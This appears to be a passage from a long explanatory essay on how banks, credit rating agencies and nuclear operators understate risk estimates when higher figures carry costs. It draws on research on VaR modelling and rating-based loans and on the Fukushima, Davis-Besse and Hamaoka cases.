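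Reverse causation would produce the opposite pattern, because a low risk estimate reduces the capital a bank needs and so makes it look better capitalized. Plosser and Santos found the low estimates at banks that looked poorly capitalized. They also compared the estimates with the interest rates on the loans. Banks charge more for loans they think are risky, so an honest estimate of risk should help to predict the rate. The estimates from poorly capitalized banks predicted it less well. If those banks had simply become more optimistic, their estimates would presumably still have matched the rates they charged.

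Their comparison resembles the experiment with forensic experts in that everyone judges the same case, but nobody randomly assigned the banks high or low capital. A bank short of capital may know less, as the struggling dam owner may, though that would explain worse estimates more easily than consistently lower ones.

### Choosing the softer method

A bank can also lower its VaR through how it builds its model. In *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova used reports from 17 large banks between 2002 and 2019 to study three choices that the rules leave open.

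The most important choice in a bank's risk model is how to simulate possible losses. In historical simulation, the bank takes the price changes of past days and calculates what each would do to its current holdings. In Monte Carlo simulation, it uses past data to estimate how prices move together, then generates thousands of random scenarios, including some that have never happened. Banks that used Monte Carlo reported a value at risk (VaR) 19% higher than other banks did in the same quarter. When the researchers also compared each bank only with itself, the difference fell to 10%. That result was of borderline statistical significance, partly because banks seldom change method.

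The second choice is whether to model the ten-day VaR directly or calculate a one-day figure and multiply it by the square root of ten. Scaling up from one day gave a VaR about 13% higher. The third choice is how much past data to use, with a minimum of one year. Banks that used more than the minimum reported a VaR about 50% higher, but almost no bank changed its practice during the period, so this figure compares one set of banks with another.

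For a bank that wants to save capital, the ideal model gives a low VaR and few exceptions. Mariathasan and colleagues found that softer modelling choices, which give a lower VaR, came close to this ideal in normal times. Banks using Monte Carlo had 57% fewer exceptions, but the average for all banks was only 0.35 a quarter, and it takes about 1.25 a quarter to reach the yellow zone, where the multiplier rises. A bank could therefore use a softer method and have more exceptions without reaching that zone. On average, banks with little equity were 30% less likely to make the choices that give a higher VaR.

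Banks can have legitimate reasons to prefer a softer method. Historical simulation is simpler, easier to explain, and doesn't depend on assumptions about the shape of losses. A longer data window also isn't always better. Banks that used one had 38% more exceptions, mainly because the calm years in their data made the crisis look less likely in 2008 and 2009. A bank with a lower VaR might just have a safer portfolio, but the newer version of the paper, *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks* (Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova, 2026), reports that banks with a softer simulation method had higher actual market risk and lower reported risk.

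The pattern was different for bigger model changes, which need a supervisor's approval. The banks reported 252 such changes, of which around 60% lowered their capital requirements. Banks with little equity were 12% to 14% less likely than others to move to a stricter model, but no more likely to move to a looser one. Mariathasan and colleagues suggest that these banks ask for looser models more often and that supervisors refuse. They had no data on refused requests, so this is a guess, but it fits their finding that the gap between weak and strong banks narrowed in countries with more supervisors per bank.

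### Whether penalties improve reporting

If the multiplier worked as intended, a bank with many exceptions would adopt a stricter model and then have fewer. Sizova tested this using the model changes that banks announced, but she got opposite results in two drafts of her paper, so neither is strong evidence. The 2021 draft covered 19 banks up to 2016 and counted 98 changes, of which 53 loosened the model and 30 tightened it. Each extra exception in the past year made a bank about three percentage points more likely to switch to a stricter model. In the 2022 draft, which covered 17 banks up to 2019, banks with more exceptions were less likely to switch to a stricter model.

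In both drafts, banks that moved to a stricter model did not get better results afterwards. In the 2021 draft, they had nearly three times as many exceptions as banks that had kept their old models. Banks change their models when markets are rough, and rough markets produce exceptions whatever the model, so this difference does not show that strict models cause exceptions. But neither draft provides evidence that penalties lead to more accurate reports.

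Sizova also looked at a 2013 change in American rules that was meant to capture trading risk better and make banks disclose more. The 2022 estimates show that, compared with banks elsewhere, American banks reported 35% less risk after the change and had 50% more exceptions. The 2021 draft estimated 43% less risk and almost two and a half times as many exceptions. New limits on trading by American banks came in at around the same time. These limits could explain the lower reported risk, but they less easily explain the extra exceptions, since a bank with a smaller portfolio should have a smaller VaR and the same number of exceptions.

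Sizova argues that banks fear penalties less than the Committee assumed. In her model, a cautious bank, which dislikes uncertain losses, will report truthfully under a mild penalty, while a less cautious one needs a heavier penalty. She concludes that the Basel penalties would suit banks more cautious than real ones, and adds that better supervision could partly compensate.

She also criticizes the newer Basel III rules for halving the penalties, so that ten exceptions add 0.5 to the multiplier instead of 1. But the rules also halve the starting multiplier, from 3 to 1.5, so ten exceptions still raise the requirement by a third. The bank in the worked example would therefore face the same proportional penalty.

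### Shrinking at the end of the year

Large banks receive another rating that affects how much capital they must hold. The Basel Committee scores them each year on how much damage their failure would do to the world's financial system, using their size, complexity, cross-border business and links to other banks. A score of 130 brings a surcharge of 1% of the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. The surcharge rises to 1.5% at 230 and rises again every 100 points after that. A bank with a score of 235 and $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets could lower its score by six points and need $5 billion less capital.

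The score has relied mostly on year-end balance sheets, so a bank can lower it by looking smaller on that date. Behn, Mangiante, Parisi and colleagues found in *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (2022) that large banks cut back several of the activities that count towards the score at year-end. Banks made deeper cuts when they had more to gain and when their balance sheets were easier to adjust. Berry, Khan and Rezende found in *How Do U.S. Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Their Capital Surcharges?* (2020) that American banks lowered their scores mainly by reducing their derivatives contracts in the fourth quarter.

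The surcharge may not explain the whole drop, because some business slows in late December anyway and other charges on banks also use year-end figures. But seasonal slowing is a weaker explanation for why the banks with most to gain cut back furthest. Unlike a VaR that is too low, the reported figures are correct, because the bank is smaller on 31 December, but they are a poor guide to its size in the rest of the year. In 2024 the Committee proposed using averages over the year instead, so a bank would have to stay smaller for months to get the same benefit.

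### The rules in 2026

The Basel Committee now lists its 1996 backtesting framework as superseded. Under the current Basel standards, trading capital depends on expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, instead of VaR, the loss level at which those worst days begin. Banks still use VaR for backtesting, and exceptions still determine the multiplier. The Committee has also narrowed what banks may model. A single standard formula replaces banks' own models for operational risk, which covers losses from causes such as fraud and computer failures. For loans to large companies, banks may no longer estimate every input themselves.

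Supervisors now test individual trading desks as well as the whole bank, as the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* sets out. This is the biggest change to the incentive. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level has to use the standard formula. In the worked example, a bank that reported 70% of its true VaR could expect about 13 exceptions. If a desk did the same, its chance of losing the use of its model would be slightly above 50%, which is a far stronger deterrent than a multiplier that stops rising.

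The output floor also limits the gain from under-reporting. A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets with its own models and again with the standard formulas, and may not go below 72.5% of the standard total. Suppose trading is the bank's only business and the standard formula would require $400 million of capital. The floor is then $290 million. The bank that reports a VaR of $70 million needs $290 million instead of $280 million, and reporting $50 million would not reduce the requirement further. The floor works even if nobody detects the under-reporting. But it can also raise the requirement for honest banks whose risks really are low, and banks can still gain by under-reporting until they reach the floor. The floor is also only as good as the standard formulas, which in many countries rely partly on credit ratings.

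These standards have no legal force until each country adopts them, and countries have moved at different speeds. The European Union is phasing in the floor, at 55% in 2026 and 72.5% from 2030. At 55%, the floor in the example would be $220 million, too low to affect the bank that reports $70 million. The EU has also postponed the new trading rules to January 2027, so its banks still calculate trading capital from VaR with the old multiplier of 3 to 4. Britain plans to start its version of the reforms in 2027. In the United States, the Federal Reserve proposed in 2023 to stop large banks from using their own models for credit and operational risk, while still allowing them for trading. After heavy opposition from banks, the regulators said they would rewrite the proposal.

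Some banks have voluntarily given up their own models. According to headlines on Risk.net's page *Internal models*, no Canadian bank was using one when Canada's new trading rules began, partly because of the cost of upgrading technology. A bank on the standard formula has far less room to choose a convenient VaR, though its capital also follows its actual risks less closely.

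## Credit rating agencies and contracts that depend on their ratings

Unlike a bank that uses its own risk model, a credit rating agency doesn't bear the costs of a worse rating. But the company it rates usually pays for the rating, an arrangement called issuer-pays, so the agency is in the same position as the outside inspector in the dam example.

The two main agencies, S&P and Moody's, grade borrowers in about twenty steps, called notches. S&P's grades run from AAA, the safest, through AA, A and BBB down to D, for default. Grades of BBB− and better count as investment grade, and regulations restrict how much lower-rated debt some investors may hold. A downgrade to a worse grade raises the hazard rating.

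### Loans that cost more after a downgrade

Performance-sensitive debt has a contract that ties the interest rate to a measure of the borrower's financial health, such as its credit rating or its ratio of debt to cash flow. When the rate depends on the credit rating, a downgrade can raise the borrower's interest payments. The lender receives more interest as the risk grows, without renegotiating each time. Herpfer and Maturana, in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, put the market at more than $2 trillion, of which $900 billion depends on credit ratings alone.

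One of their examples is a $2.25 billion credit line that Disney arranged in 2005. At a grade of A+ or A, Disney would pay 13 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) above LIBOR, then the standard benchmark for such loans. At A− it would pay 14. A downgrade from A+ to A would cost Disney nothing, but one from A to A− would cost $225,000 a year if it had borrowed the full amount. At the bottom of the schedule it would pay 30 basis points, or about $3.8 million a year more than at A on the same borrowing.

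### Fewer and later downgrades

Herpfer and Maturana tested whether agencies are less likely to downgrade a borrower when the downgrade would cost it more. Their sample covers 1,988 loans to 510 companies between 2000 and 2016. For each loan in each quarter, they calculated how much the interest rate would rise if the borrower's rating fell by one notch, then checked whether an agency downgraded the borrower. The rise averaged 13.7 basis points, and the median cost was $520,000 a year.

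In an average quarter, a borrower had a 2.57% chance of a downgrade. When the cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation (about 12 basis points) higher, that chance was 0.67 percentage points lower, or roughly a quarter. Among borrowers that the agencies did eventually downgrade, the same increase in cost was associated with a delay of about 155 days, during which the lender would have kept receiving the lower interest rate. The estimate of the delay is less certain because it comes from only 247 observations.

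Companies choose these loans, which complicates the comparison. Managers who privately expect good years have little reason to avoid a steep schedule, so their companies would have fewer downgrades even if every rating were honest. Companies can also choose the agency that rates them most favorably. To address both problems, the researchers compared each company with itself in different quarters, adjusting for its current grade, size, debt and profits, and for conditions affecting all borrowers.

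In a stricter test, they followed individual loans. A loan's schedule stays the same, but the cost of the next downgrade changes as the borrower's rating changes, as it would for Disney between A+ and A. The effect was about twice as large, at 1.43 percentage points, though less precisely estimated. It also persisted when they excluded the first two years of each loan, the period in which managers' private information should matter most.

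The most persuasive test compares cases where an agency's own grade set the interest rate with cases where it did not. When two agencies disagreed, the researchers treated the better grade as the one that counted. S&P was reluctant to make a costly downgrade when its own grade counted, but not otherwise. Moody's showed a similar pattern, with weaker statistical support. If the borrowers were healthier than they looked, S&P should have been equally reluctant in both situations.

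An honest agency could still miss bad news that a borrower hides, and the borrowers with the most to lose have the strongest reason to hide it. The researchers tested this by looking at oil, gas and mining companies after commodity prices halved in 2014 and 2015, which nobody could hide. The agencies mainly downgraded the companies that a downgrade would cost little. But there were only 16 downgrades in this group, so a few unusual companies could have affected the result.

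### Clients who bring in more business

If agencies hold back to protect their income, they should do so most for their best customers. Herpfer and Maturana had no data on fees, so they used two substitutes: how much a company had borrowed through loans in the previous four years, and whether it was rated below investment grade. They used the second because such companies received 19% of Moody's corporate ratings in 2020 but brought in 36% of the revenue.

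Both results were in the same direction. A one-standard-deviation rise in the cost of a downgrade cut the quarterly chance of a downgrade by about 3 percentage points for companies below investment grade and by half a point for other companies. Agencies downgrade weak companies more often anyway, so the difference is smaller in proportion. The result for past borrowing was no longer statistically significant when the researchers followed individual loans.

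These findings suggest that the costs a downgrade would impose on a borrower can influence its rating agency, because the agency earns fees from the borrower, even if no one asks for a favor. An analyst who knows how a downgrade would affect an important client may want more evidence before making it.

### Moody's adjustments and its reputation

Kraft (2015), in *Do rating agencies cater?*, examined the adjustments Moody's makes when it rates a company. Moody's adds off-balance-sheet debts to the company's reported accounts, and it also adjusts for "soft" factors, such as the quality of management, which leave more room for judgment. Kraft found that these adjustments were more favorable to companies with rating-based loans than to other companies, including when the borrowers had suffered an economic shock.

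This comparison is between different companies, so it is more exposed to self-selection than comparing each company with itself. Companies may also respond to the rules by changing their finances. Kisgen (2018), in *The Real and Financial Effects of Credit Ratings*, found that companies changed their borrowing and investment after Moody's revised its adjustments for debt. The response was strongest near the investment-grade line and where a downgrade had consequences under bond contracts. A company that avoids a downgrade by paying off debt has become safer and deserves its grade. In their sample, however, Herpfer and Maturana found that companies facing costlier downgrades did not borrow or invest differently.

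Kraft found that Moody's favored borrowers less when they were close to the investment-grade line or the line for the best short-term ratings, and when a third agency, Fitch, also rated them. Kraft's explanation is that a generous rating puts Moody's reputation at greater risk in these cases. A mistake near an important threshold attracts attention, and another agency's rating makes a mistake easier to spot. Similarly, in the dam model, a larger loss from a wrong "sound" rating lowers the inspector's line.

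Other evidence casts doubt on both circumstances. Herpfer and Maturana found that agencies were just as reluctant to make costly downgrades at BBB−, the last investment grade, as elsewhere. Some investors may want an agency to hold back there, since a downgrade could force them to sell. Herpfer and Maturana also cite Becker and Milbourn, who found that competition from Fitch lowered the quality of ratings from S&P and Moody's. Kraft's result can still be right, because having another agency gives investors a second opinion but also gives the borrower an alternative. Which effect is stronger may depend on whether the borrower already has both ratings or is still deciding whom to hire.

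### Whether lenders notice

When an agency delays a downgrade, the lender loses the extra interest that the schedule promised. Herpfer and Maturana found signs that banks expect this. Among loans to the same company, a schedule that was one standard deviation steeper went with an opening rate 3.7 to 4.7 basis points higher, or about 3% to 4% of the average margin. One would expect a lower opening rate, since a steeper schedule gives the lender more protection. Herpfer and Maturana's explanation is that banks know this protection is less reliable when a downgrade would cost the borrower more.

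Bannier and Wiemann (2014), in *Performance-sensitive debt*, reached the opposite conclusion on price. They found that loans allowing larger rating-based rate increases started with lower rates, and that the borrowers later performed better. If steep schedules do encourage companies to manage themselves well, some of the missing downgrades were not warranted. Herpfer and Maturana found no such improvement among their borrowers. Their evidence that agencies hold back on downgrades is fairly strong because it comes from several different tests, but their account of how banks price this risk is less certain.

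Banks can also pass the problem on to other investors by selling them the loans. The extra yield on loans with costly downgrades shrank about a year after the loans began, as other investors bought them, perhaps without realizing that the agencies were slow to downgrade. This evidence is tentative because only 75 loans in the sample had market prices. If it is right, the banks best placed to watch the agencies have little reason to do so.

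Penalties had no visible effect either. In 2015, S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims by the US government over its ratings of mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis, and renewed its commitment to accurate ratings. Herpfer and Maturana found that agencies were no more willing to make costly downgrades afterwards. However, their data end less than two years after the settlement, a short time to detect a change in such rare events. The settlement also concerned a different kind of rating, so it may not have made analysts fear a penalty for downgrading ordinary companies too slowly.

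### When regulation rewards a good grade

Regulators also attach obligations to ratings, and these can affect investors as well as borrowers. *How Do Credit Ratings Affect Bank Lending Under Capital Constraints?*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, explains that a worse outside rating on a bank's loans raises their weight in its capital calculation. The bank's capital ratio then falls, even if the borrowers are no more likely to default.

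American insurers face similar rules on their bonds. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, lists the charges set by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which coordinates regulation among the states:

| Grade on S&P's scale | Capital needed for $100 million of bonds |
|---|---|
| AAA to A− | $0.4 million |
| BBB+ to BBB− | $1.3 million |
| BB+ to BB− | $4.6 million |
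| B+ to B− | $10 million |
| CCC+ to CCC− | $23 million |
| CC and below | $30 million |

An insurer with $100 million of BB+ bonds would need $3.3 million less capital if the bonds were rated one notch higher, at BBB−. If capital costs the insurer 6% a year more than other funding, the higher rating saves it about $200,000 a year, whether or not the bonds have become safer.

The economists Christian Opp, Marcus Opp and Milton Harris developed a theory of how such rules affect rating agencies. Without the rules, investors pay more for a bond with a good grade only if they believe they can learn something about its risk from the grade, so an agency that hands out good grades carelessly will eventually have nothing to sell. Once the rules reward the grade itself, investors will pay more for a highly graded bond even if they learn nothing from the grade, and the agency can collect part of that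 extra value in fees. If the reward is large enough, the agency earns more by supplying good grades than by doing the costly work of telling good bonds from bad ones.

In this theory, reputation does less to restrain the agency because its customers know that the grade is generous and want it anyway. The people the capital rules are meant to protect, such as an insurer's policyholders, bear the risk but don't choose the agency.

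### An agency that investors paid

If the borrower's fees were the only source of pressure, an agency paid by investors should give more accurate ratings, since investors lose money when a bond defaults. Fazeli tested this on Egan-Jones, a smaller American agency that investors paid during his study period, mid-2013 to mid-2015. He argues that insurers wanted bonds with high yields but low capital charges, so an agency that served them had a reason to be generous to high-yielding bonds.

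One additional generous rating can lower the charge even when other agencies disagree. Under the insurance rules, if a bond has two ratings, the worse one counts. If it has three or more, the second worst counts. Suppose one agency rates a bond BB+ and another rates it BBB−. The insurer must use BB+ and hold $4.6 million for every $100 million. If a third agency then rates the bond BBB, the second-worst rating is BBB−, and the insurer must hold only $1.3 million.

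Fazeli analyzed 768 ratings that Egan-Jones gave to recently issued bonds, most or all of them in the three safest insurance categories. He ranked the bonds by yield within each category. A higher yield usually means that investors see more risk. But after adjusting for features of the bond and the company's finances, he found that Egan-Jones rated the high-yielding bonds more favorably. The quarter of bonds with the highest yields had about 65% lower odds of being in a worse category than the quarter with the lowest yields. Moody's ratings showed no clear link with yield.

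This is a single-author working paper, and parts of its evidence conflict. An upgrade saves an insurer capital only if it moves the bond into a better insurance category, so any favorable treatment should be greatest for bonds one notch below the next category. Egan-Jones seemed more generous to bonds just below A−, but harsher at the line between BB+ and BBB−, where an upgrade saves far more capital. Both results are statistically weak, and the second comes from bonds issued by only 27 companies. The test that found a difference between Egan-Jones and Moody's also used smaller margins of error for Egan-Jones than Fazeli's main analysis did, so the difference may be less certain than it appears.

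Other evidence favors Egan-Jones. US regulators approved the agency in December 2007, which allowed investors to use its ratings to meet regulatory requirements. If such uses corrupt ratings, the quality of its ratings should have fallen afterwards. Fazeli reports that Bruno, Cornaggia and Cornaggia found no material decline. They also found that Egan-Jones reacted to economic changes faster than Moody's and treated good and bad news more evenly. Taking fees from investors may therefore make ratings more timely while still leaving some pressure to be generous. The Egan-Jones study is too weak to establish that pressure by itself, but it gives a reason to doubt that changing who pays would remove it.

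Insurers' use of ratings was still causing arguments in April 2026, when the Financial Times' *Rating agencies in public brawl over scores for private credit* described a dispute over private letter ratings, which insurers and other investors use when a loan or bond has no public rating. Smaller agencies dominate this market. Ann Rutledge, a former Moody's analyst, told the newspaper that risk was building up in the insurance industry without proper monitoring. She now runs a competing agency, so she has a commercial interest in the dispute. But outsiders have more difficulty spotting a generous rating when it is private, because they cannot readily compare it with another agency's opinion or with what later happens to the borrower.

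## Nuclear hazard estimates and accident ratings

A nuclear accident receives its INES level after it happens. Long before any accident, a plant's owner has to estimate the worst earthquake, tsunami or equipment failure the plant might face. This estimate carries obligations even though it is not a level on a scale, because a high figure can mean years of construction or a shutdown.

There are too few cases of either kind for statistics, so the evidence comes from documents and witnesses. In some cases, these show that the cost of a higher figure influenced the people who chose a lower one. In others, they show only that someone with a reason to aim low was free to do so. Sometimes the only evidence is a number that turned out to be too low.

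### The Fukushima accident ratings

The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 knocked out the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and the fuel in three of its reactors melted over the next few days. Japan's regulator at the time, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), issued these provisional INES ratings:

| Date in 2011 | What NISA rated | Level | Meaning on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
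| 12 March | Unit 1 | 4 | Accident with local consequences |
| 18 March | Units 1, 2 and 3, separately | 5 | Accident with wider consequences |
| 12 April | Units 1, 2 and 3 together | 7 | Major accident |

Critics accused the government of delay, and others had assessed the accident as more severe much sooner. The head of France's nuclear safety authority put it at level 6 on 15 March. On 25 March, the newspaper Asahi Shimbun added up the release rates that Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, an advisory body, had been using to predict where the fallout would go. The total was between 30,000 and 110,000 terabecquerels of radioactive iodine, and level 7 begins at several tens of thousands.

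NISA gave two reasons for the jump to level 7 on 12 April. It had a new estimate of the total release, equivalent to 370,000 terabecquerels of iodine (the Commission estimated 630,000), and it had started to treat the three reactors as a single event. Combining the reactors made very little difference, because a third of 370,000 is about 123,000, enough for an average reactor to reach level 7 by itself.

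The new release estimate is a better explanation, but most of the radioactive material had escaped in mid-March. NISA could not have known the amount immediately, since monitoring posts around the plant had lost power and nobody could look inside the reactors. But by late March, the Commission's figures pointed to level 6 or 7. One of its members, Seiji Shiroya, told the New York Times in April that rating the accident level 7 immediately could have caused panic. However, his commission did not assign the rating, and avoiding panic is a different motive from avoiding costly obligations.

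A higher INES level would mainly have harmed reputations. INES levels do not trigger evacuations, and by the evening of 12 March, a month before the level 7 rating, the government had already told everyone within 20 km of the plant to leave. NISA had a reason to delay raising the level, because it belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The Fukushima ratings therefore show that NISA had an opportunity to choose a lower level to protect the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), or the government, but they are not good evidence that it did so.

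A later rating at the same site is even weaker evidence that costly obligations push ratings down. In August 2013, TEPCO found that about 300 tonnes of highly radioactive water had leaked from a storage tank. The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which had replaced NISA, first rated the leak at level 1. Within days it had better data and proposed level 3, based on an estimate of how much radioactivity had escaped. It confirmed that level on 28 August after consulting the IAEA, whose main question was why Japan had rated this leak and not earlier ones.

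### TEPCO's tsunami estimate

The more serious accusation about Fukushima concerns what TEPCO did three years before the accident. In 2002, a government panel of earthquake researchers concluded that a major tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including the stretch off Fukushima, where none had been recorded. In 2008, a TEPCO subsidiary used this conclusion to calculate that a tsunami might reach about 15.7 metres at Fukushima Daiichi. The plant's defenses were designed for 5.7 metres, and its main buildings stood 10 metres above the sea.

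TEPCO staff took the tsunami estimate to Sakae Muto, a senior executive in the nuclear division, in June 2008. By the end of July, they had told him that a seawall might cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years. Muto decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question before acting on the estimate. TEPCO gave the estimate to NISA on 7 March 2011. Four days later, a tsunami flooded the area around the reactors to a height of up to about 15.5 metres.

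A commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the accident was man-made, and that TEPCO and its regulators had known of the danger and put off dealing with it. It also criticized the choice of the engineering society, whose tsunami committee included many people from the power industry. Some evidence suggests that cost influenced the decision. A TEPCO manager told prosecutors that the company's leaders had been ready to use the panel's assumption until they learned that it put the tsunami above 10 metres, which could mean expensive works and a forced shutdown. TEPCO was already losing money because an earthquake in 2007 had closed its largest plant. In October 2012, TEPCO's reform task force acknowledged that staff had feared new measures against severe accidents would lead to shutdowns and strengthen the antinuclear movement.

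TEPCO argued in its defense that the estimate was unproven. The panel had expressed low confidence in this part of its assessment, and the government's disaster management council had not adopted it. On this view, the 15.7-metre figure was a trial calculation, and asking specialists to check it was the normal next step.

Japanese courts have disagreed about this defense. In 2019, the Tokyo District Court acquitted Muto and two other former executives of criminal negligence. It doubted the manager's account and held that the estimate was not reliable enough to oblige them to shut the plant. Higher courts upheld the acquittals, most recently the Supreme Court in 2025. In a shareholder lawsuit, however, the same district court ruled in 2022 that the panel's assessment was reliable enough to require action, and that TEPCO could have fitted watertight doors in time. It ordered four former executives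 to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen. The Tokyo High Court overturned that judgment in June 2025. The Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the state was not liable to residents, because the tsunami was so much larger than predicted that a seawall designed for the estimate would probably not have kept it out.

TEPCO clearly had the opportunity to under-rate the hazard, but its motive is disputed. Whether it did under-rate the hazard depends on how much weight its evidence deserved in 2008, which can't be judged from the height of the 2011 tsunami. Japan Atomic Power's response to similar information is better evidence. That company used the panel's assumption to improve the tsunami defenses at its Tokai plant, further down the coast, without waiting for proof. Muto's request for another study may have been sincere, but it also postponed a large bill for TEPCO when the company was short of money.

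### The inspection deadline at Davis-Besse

TEPCO's regulator received the tsunami estimate too late to act on it, but the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still had time when it had to decide what to do about the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio.

In early 2001, inspectors at another American plant found dangerous cracks in the metal tubes that carry control rods through the lid of the reactor vessel. If a tube broke off, cooling water would pour out through the hole. In August, the NRC asked the owners of the plants most likely to have such cracks to inspect the tubes by 31 December. FirstEnergy, the owner of Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the end of March 2002, when it planned to shut the plant for refueling anyway. NRC staff drafted an order that would have closed the plant, but dropped it when FirstEnergy agreed to shut down by 16 February.

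In March, workers found that boric acid in the leaking water had eaten a large cavity through more than 15 cm of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimeter thick was holding back the reactor's high-pressure water. The plant stayed closed for two years.

In December 2002, the NRC's Inspector General, who investigates the agency from within, concluded that a wish to reduce the financial impact on FirstEnergy had largely driven the decision to let the plant run for extra weeks. He also found that the agency had in effect demanded proof of danger before it would close a plant, when its rules called for reasonable assurance of safety. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected the criticism, replying that the staff had first judged the plant safe to run for those weeks and that it was then proper to consider the owner's costs.

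Meserve was right that a regulator may consider costs, since the line society draws in the dam example also depends on them. But if officials are unsure whether a plant is safe, requiring proof of danger raises that line, and the owner benefits every week the doubt lasts. In 2004, US congressional investigators found flaws in the risk estimate the NRC had relied on, which weakens the claim that safety came first and cost second.

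Nobody at the NRC knew about the cavity, so it is not evidence that the agency ignored what it knew. An official finding did attribute a motive to the agency, but its chairman disputed it. FirstEnergy, however, admitted in a 2006 agreement with prosecutors that employees had knowingly misled the NRC about the plant's condition and past inspections so that the plant could keep running after December. The company paid $28 million.

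### Choosing the earthquake at Hamaoka

The fullest evidence comes from Hamaoka, the only nuclear plant owned by the Japanese utility Chubu Electric. It stands where seismologists expect a huge earthquake on the Nankai Trough, and the company closed it in 2011 at the government's request. To restart units 3 and 4, Chubu needed the NRA to accept its estimate of the strongest shaking the site might suffer. Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026) explains that a lower estimate could make earthquake-proofing cheaper and construction shorter. In September 2023, the NRA accepted an estimate of 1,200 gal, about 1.2 times the acceleration of gravity, according to ARY News' *Japan nuclear plant operator may have underestimated quake risks*.

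Nobody can predict exactly how a fault will shake the ground, so engineers simulate the same earthquake many times with different random numbers. Chubu Electric told the NRA that it ran 20 simulations for each scenario and used the one closest to their average, which it called the representative wave. The company's interim report of March 2026, *浜岡原子力発電所の新規制基準適合性審査における基準地震動策定に係る不適切事案に関する報告書*, describes what its staff actually did.

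From 2012 at the latest, they produced many batches, perhaps 100, of 20 simulations each, and chose the batch whose representative wave they preferred. Each representative wave was the one closest to its own batch's average, so anyone who checked only that batch would have found nothing wrong. Suppose, hypothetically, that the peaks of the representative waves average 1,000 gal across batches, with a standard deviation of 50 gal. A batch chosen at random will usually give a peak between 900 and 1,100 gal, while the lowest of 100 batches will give about 875 gal on average.

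In 2018, the NRA made the estimate harder to keep down by telling Chubu to include A-17, a fault close to the plant, and to assume that earthquakes could start nearer the surface. The company then reduced the minimum depth from 8 km to 5 km. When no batch produced a suitable wave for these scenarios, the staff put every individual wave into a spreadsheet, about 2,000 in the company's example. They kept the waves that stayed within the design spectrum, the strength of shaking already set for the plant's design at each frequency. They picked one of these waves, then chose 19 others so that the first would be the closest of the 20 to the average.

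The staff used a similar method for scenarios in which several faults rupture together. They allowed waves to exceed the design spectrum by a limited amount, such as 10%, and consulted the people responsible for the earthquake design of the buildings and equipment before choosing a scenario. The staff were therefore choosing the hazard estimate to suit the design, although the design was supposed to be based on the estimate.

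### How much the selection lowered the figure

In March 2026, Chubu had not yet worked out what a proper calculation would have given. The 1,200 gal figure came from a different method, based on records of past earthquakes, so choosing among simulations would not have lowered it directly. But that choice could have stopped the simulations from showing that 1,200 gal was too low.

Kamisawa (2026) suggests in *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion* that this was the purpose, but calls the idea a guess. The article appeared on the website of the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, an antinuclear group. The reported figures fit the idea, since the strongest shaking from the A-17 fault came to 1,115 gal horizontally and 535 gal vertically, a little below the design values of 1,200 and 600. Chubu's admission that its staff searched for waves that stayed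 within the design spectrum also fits.

The staff made another choice that hid stronger shaking. The simulation joins two methods of calculation at a chosen point. A committee of outside lawyers appointed by Chubu found that, for the A-17 fault, the staff picked a point that left out the part where the shaking of buildings grew stronger. Toyo Keizai's *中部電力･不正の背後に｢原発再稼働｣への固執､調査報告書が指摘した｢独自の正当化理論｣…異論許さず不祥事の温床に* quotes this finding. The finding shows that the choice understated the shaking, but not by how much.

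The selection extended beyond a few difficult scenarios. Chubu had submitted 225 representative waves, and by March it had confirmed from documents that staff had used one of the two methods for 108 of them. It could not yet classify another 77. In September, the lawyers published a final count of at least 208 waves with improper practices, including false explanations and concealment (Xinhua, *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator*, 2026).

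### Who found it

The NRA held its first review meeting on the shaking estimate in July 2015 and settled the figure eight years later without noticing the problem. From August 2018, employees in Chubu's nuclear civil engineering department, which produced the estimate, repeatedly objected that the documents for the NRA did not describe how the department really chose the waves. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports that whistleblowers also complained in 2019 and 2021, and that senior managers dismissed their concerns.

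The NRA received a tip from outside Chubu in February 2025. NRA officials met Chubu's staff four times between May and October, and at the last meeting they asked for the original reports from the contractor that ran the simulations. Within a month, Chubu's civil engineering department told the compliance office that the department could not reasonably explain the reports' contents to the NRA. Chubu informed the NRA on 18 December and the public on 5 January 2026.

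Staff had tried to hide what they had done, for instance by overwriting the data they had selected, according to Jiji Press' *「経営層が審査遅延を叱責」＝担当者不適切行為の要因に*. The evidence survived partly because the contractor's reports recorded some of the wave swaps. Hiroshi Yamagata, a professor of safety engineering, said in The Japan News' *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data* (2026) that such estimates take highly specialized knowledge, and that weak oversight inside the company may have let misconduct grow. His view fits Chubu's own account, in which only a few people in the department reviewed the choice of waves and did not write down their reasons.

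### Why they did it

The lawyers traced much of the pressure to delays in the review. From 2017, some executives, including then president Satoru Katsuno, scolded staff when the schedule slipped. The lawyers concluded that this could have driven staff to act improperly and to hide anything the NRA might question. They did not find that any executive had ordered the misconduct. Katsuno learned of a plan not to deal properly with the 2019 complaint, and the lawyers said he should have judged the matter more carefully.

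The scolding can't be the whole explanation, because the staff were choosing among batches by 2012, before Chubu had applied to restart the reactors. The lawyers also described a belief among the staff that they were doing the right thing, and called it a "theory of justification" peculiar to the company. This resembles motivated reasoning, but the false explanations and overwritten data suggest that at least some staff knew the NRA would not accept what they were doing.

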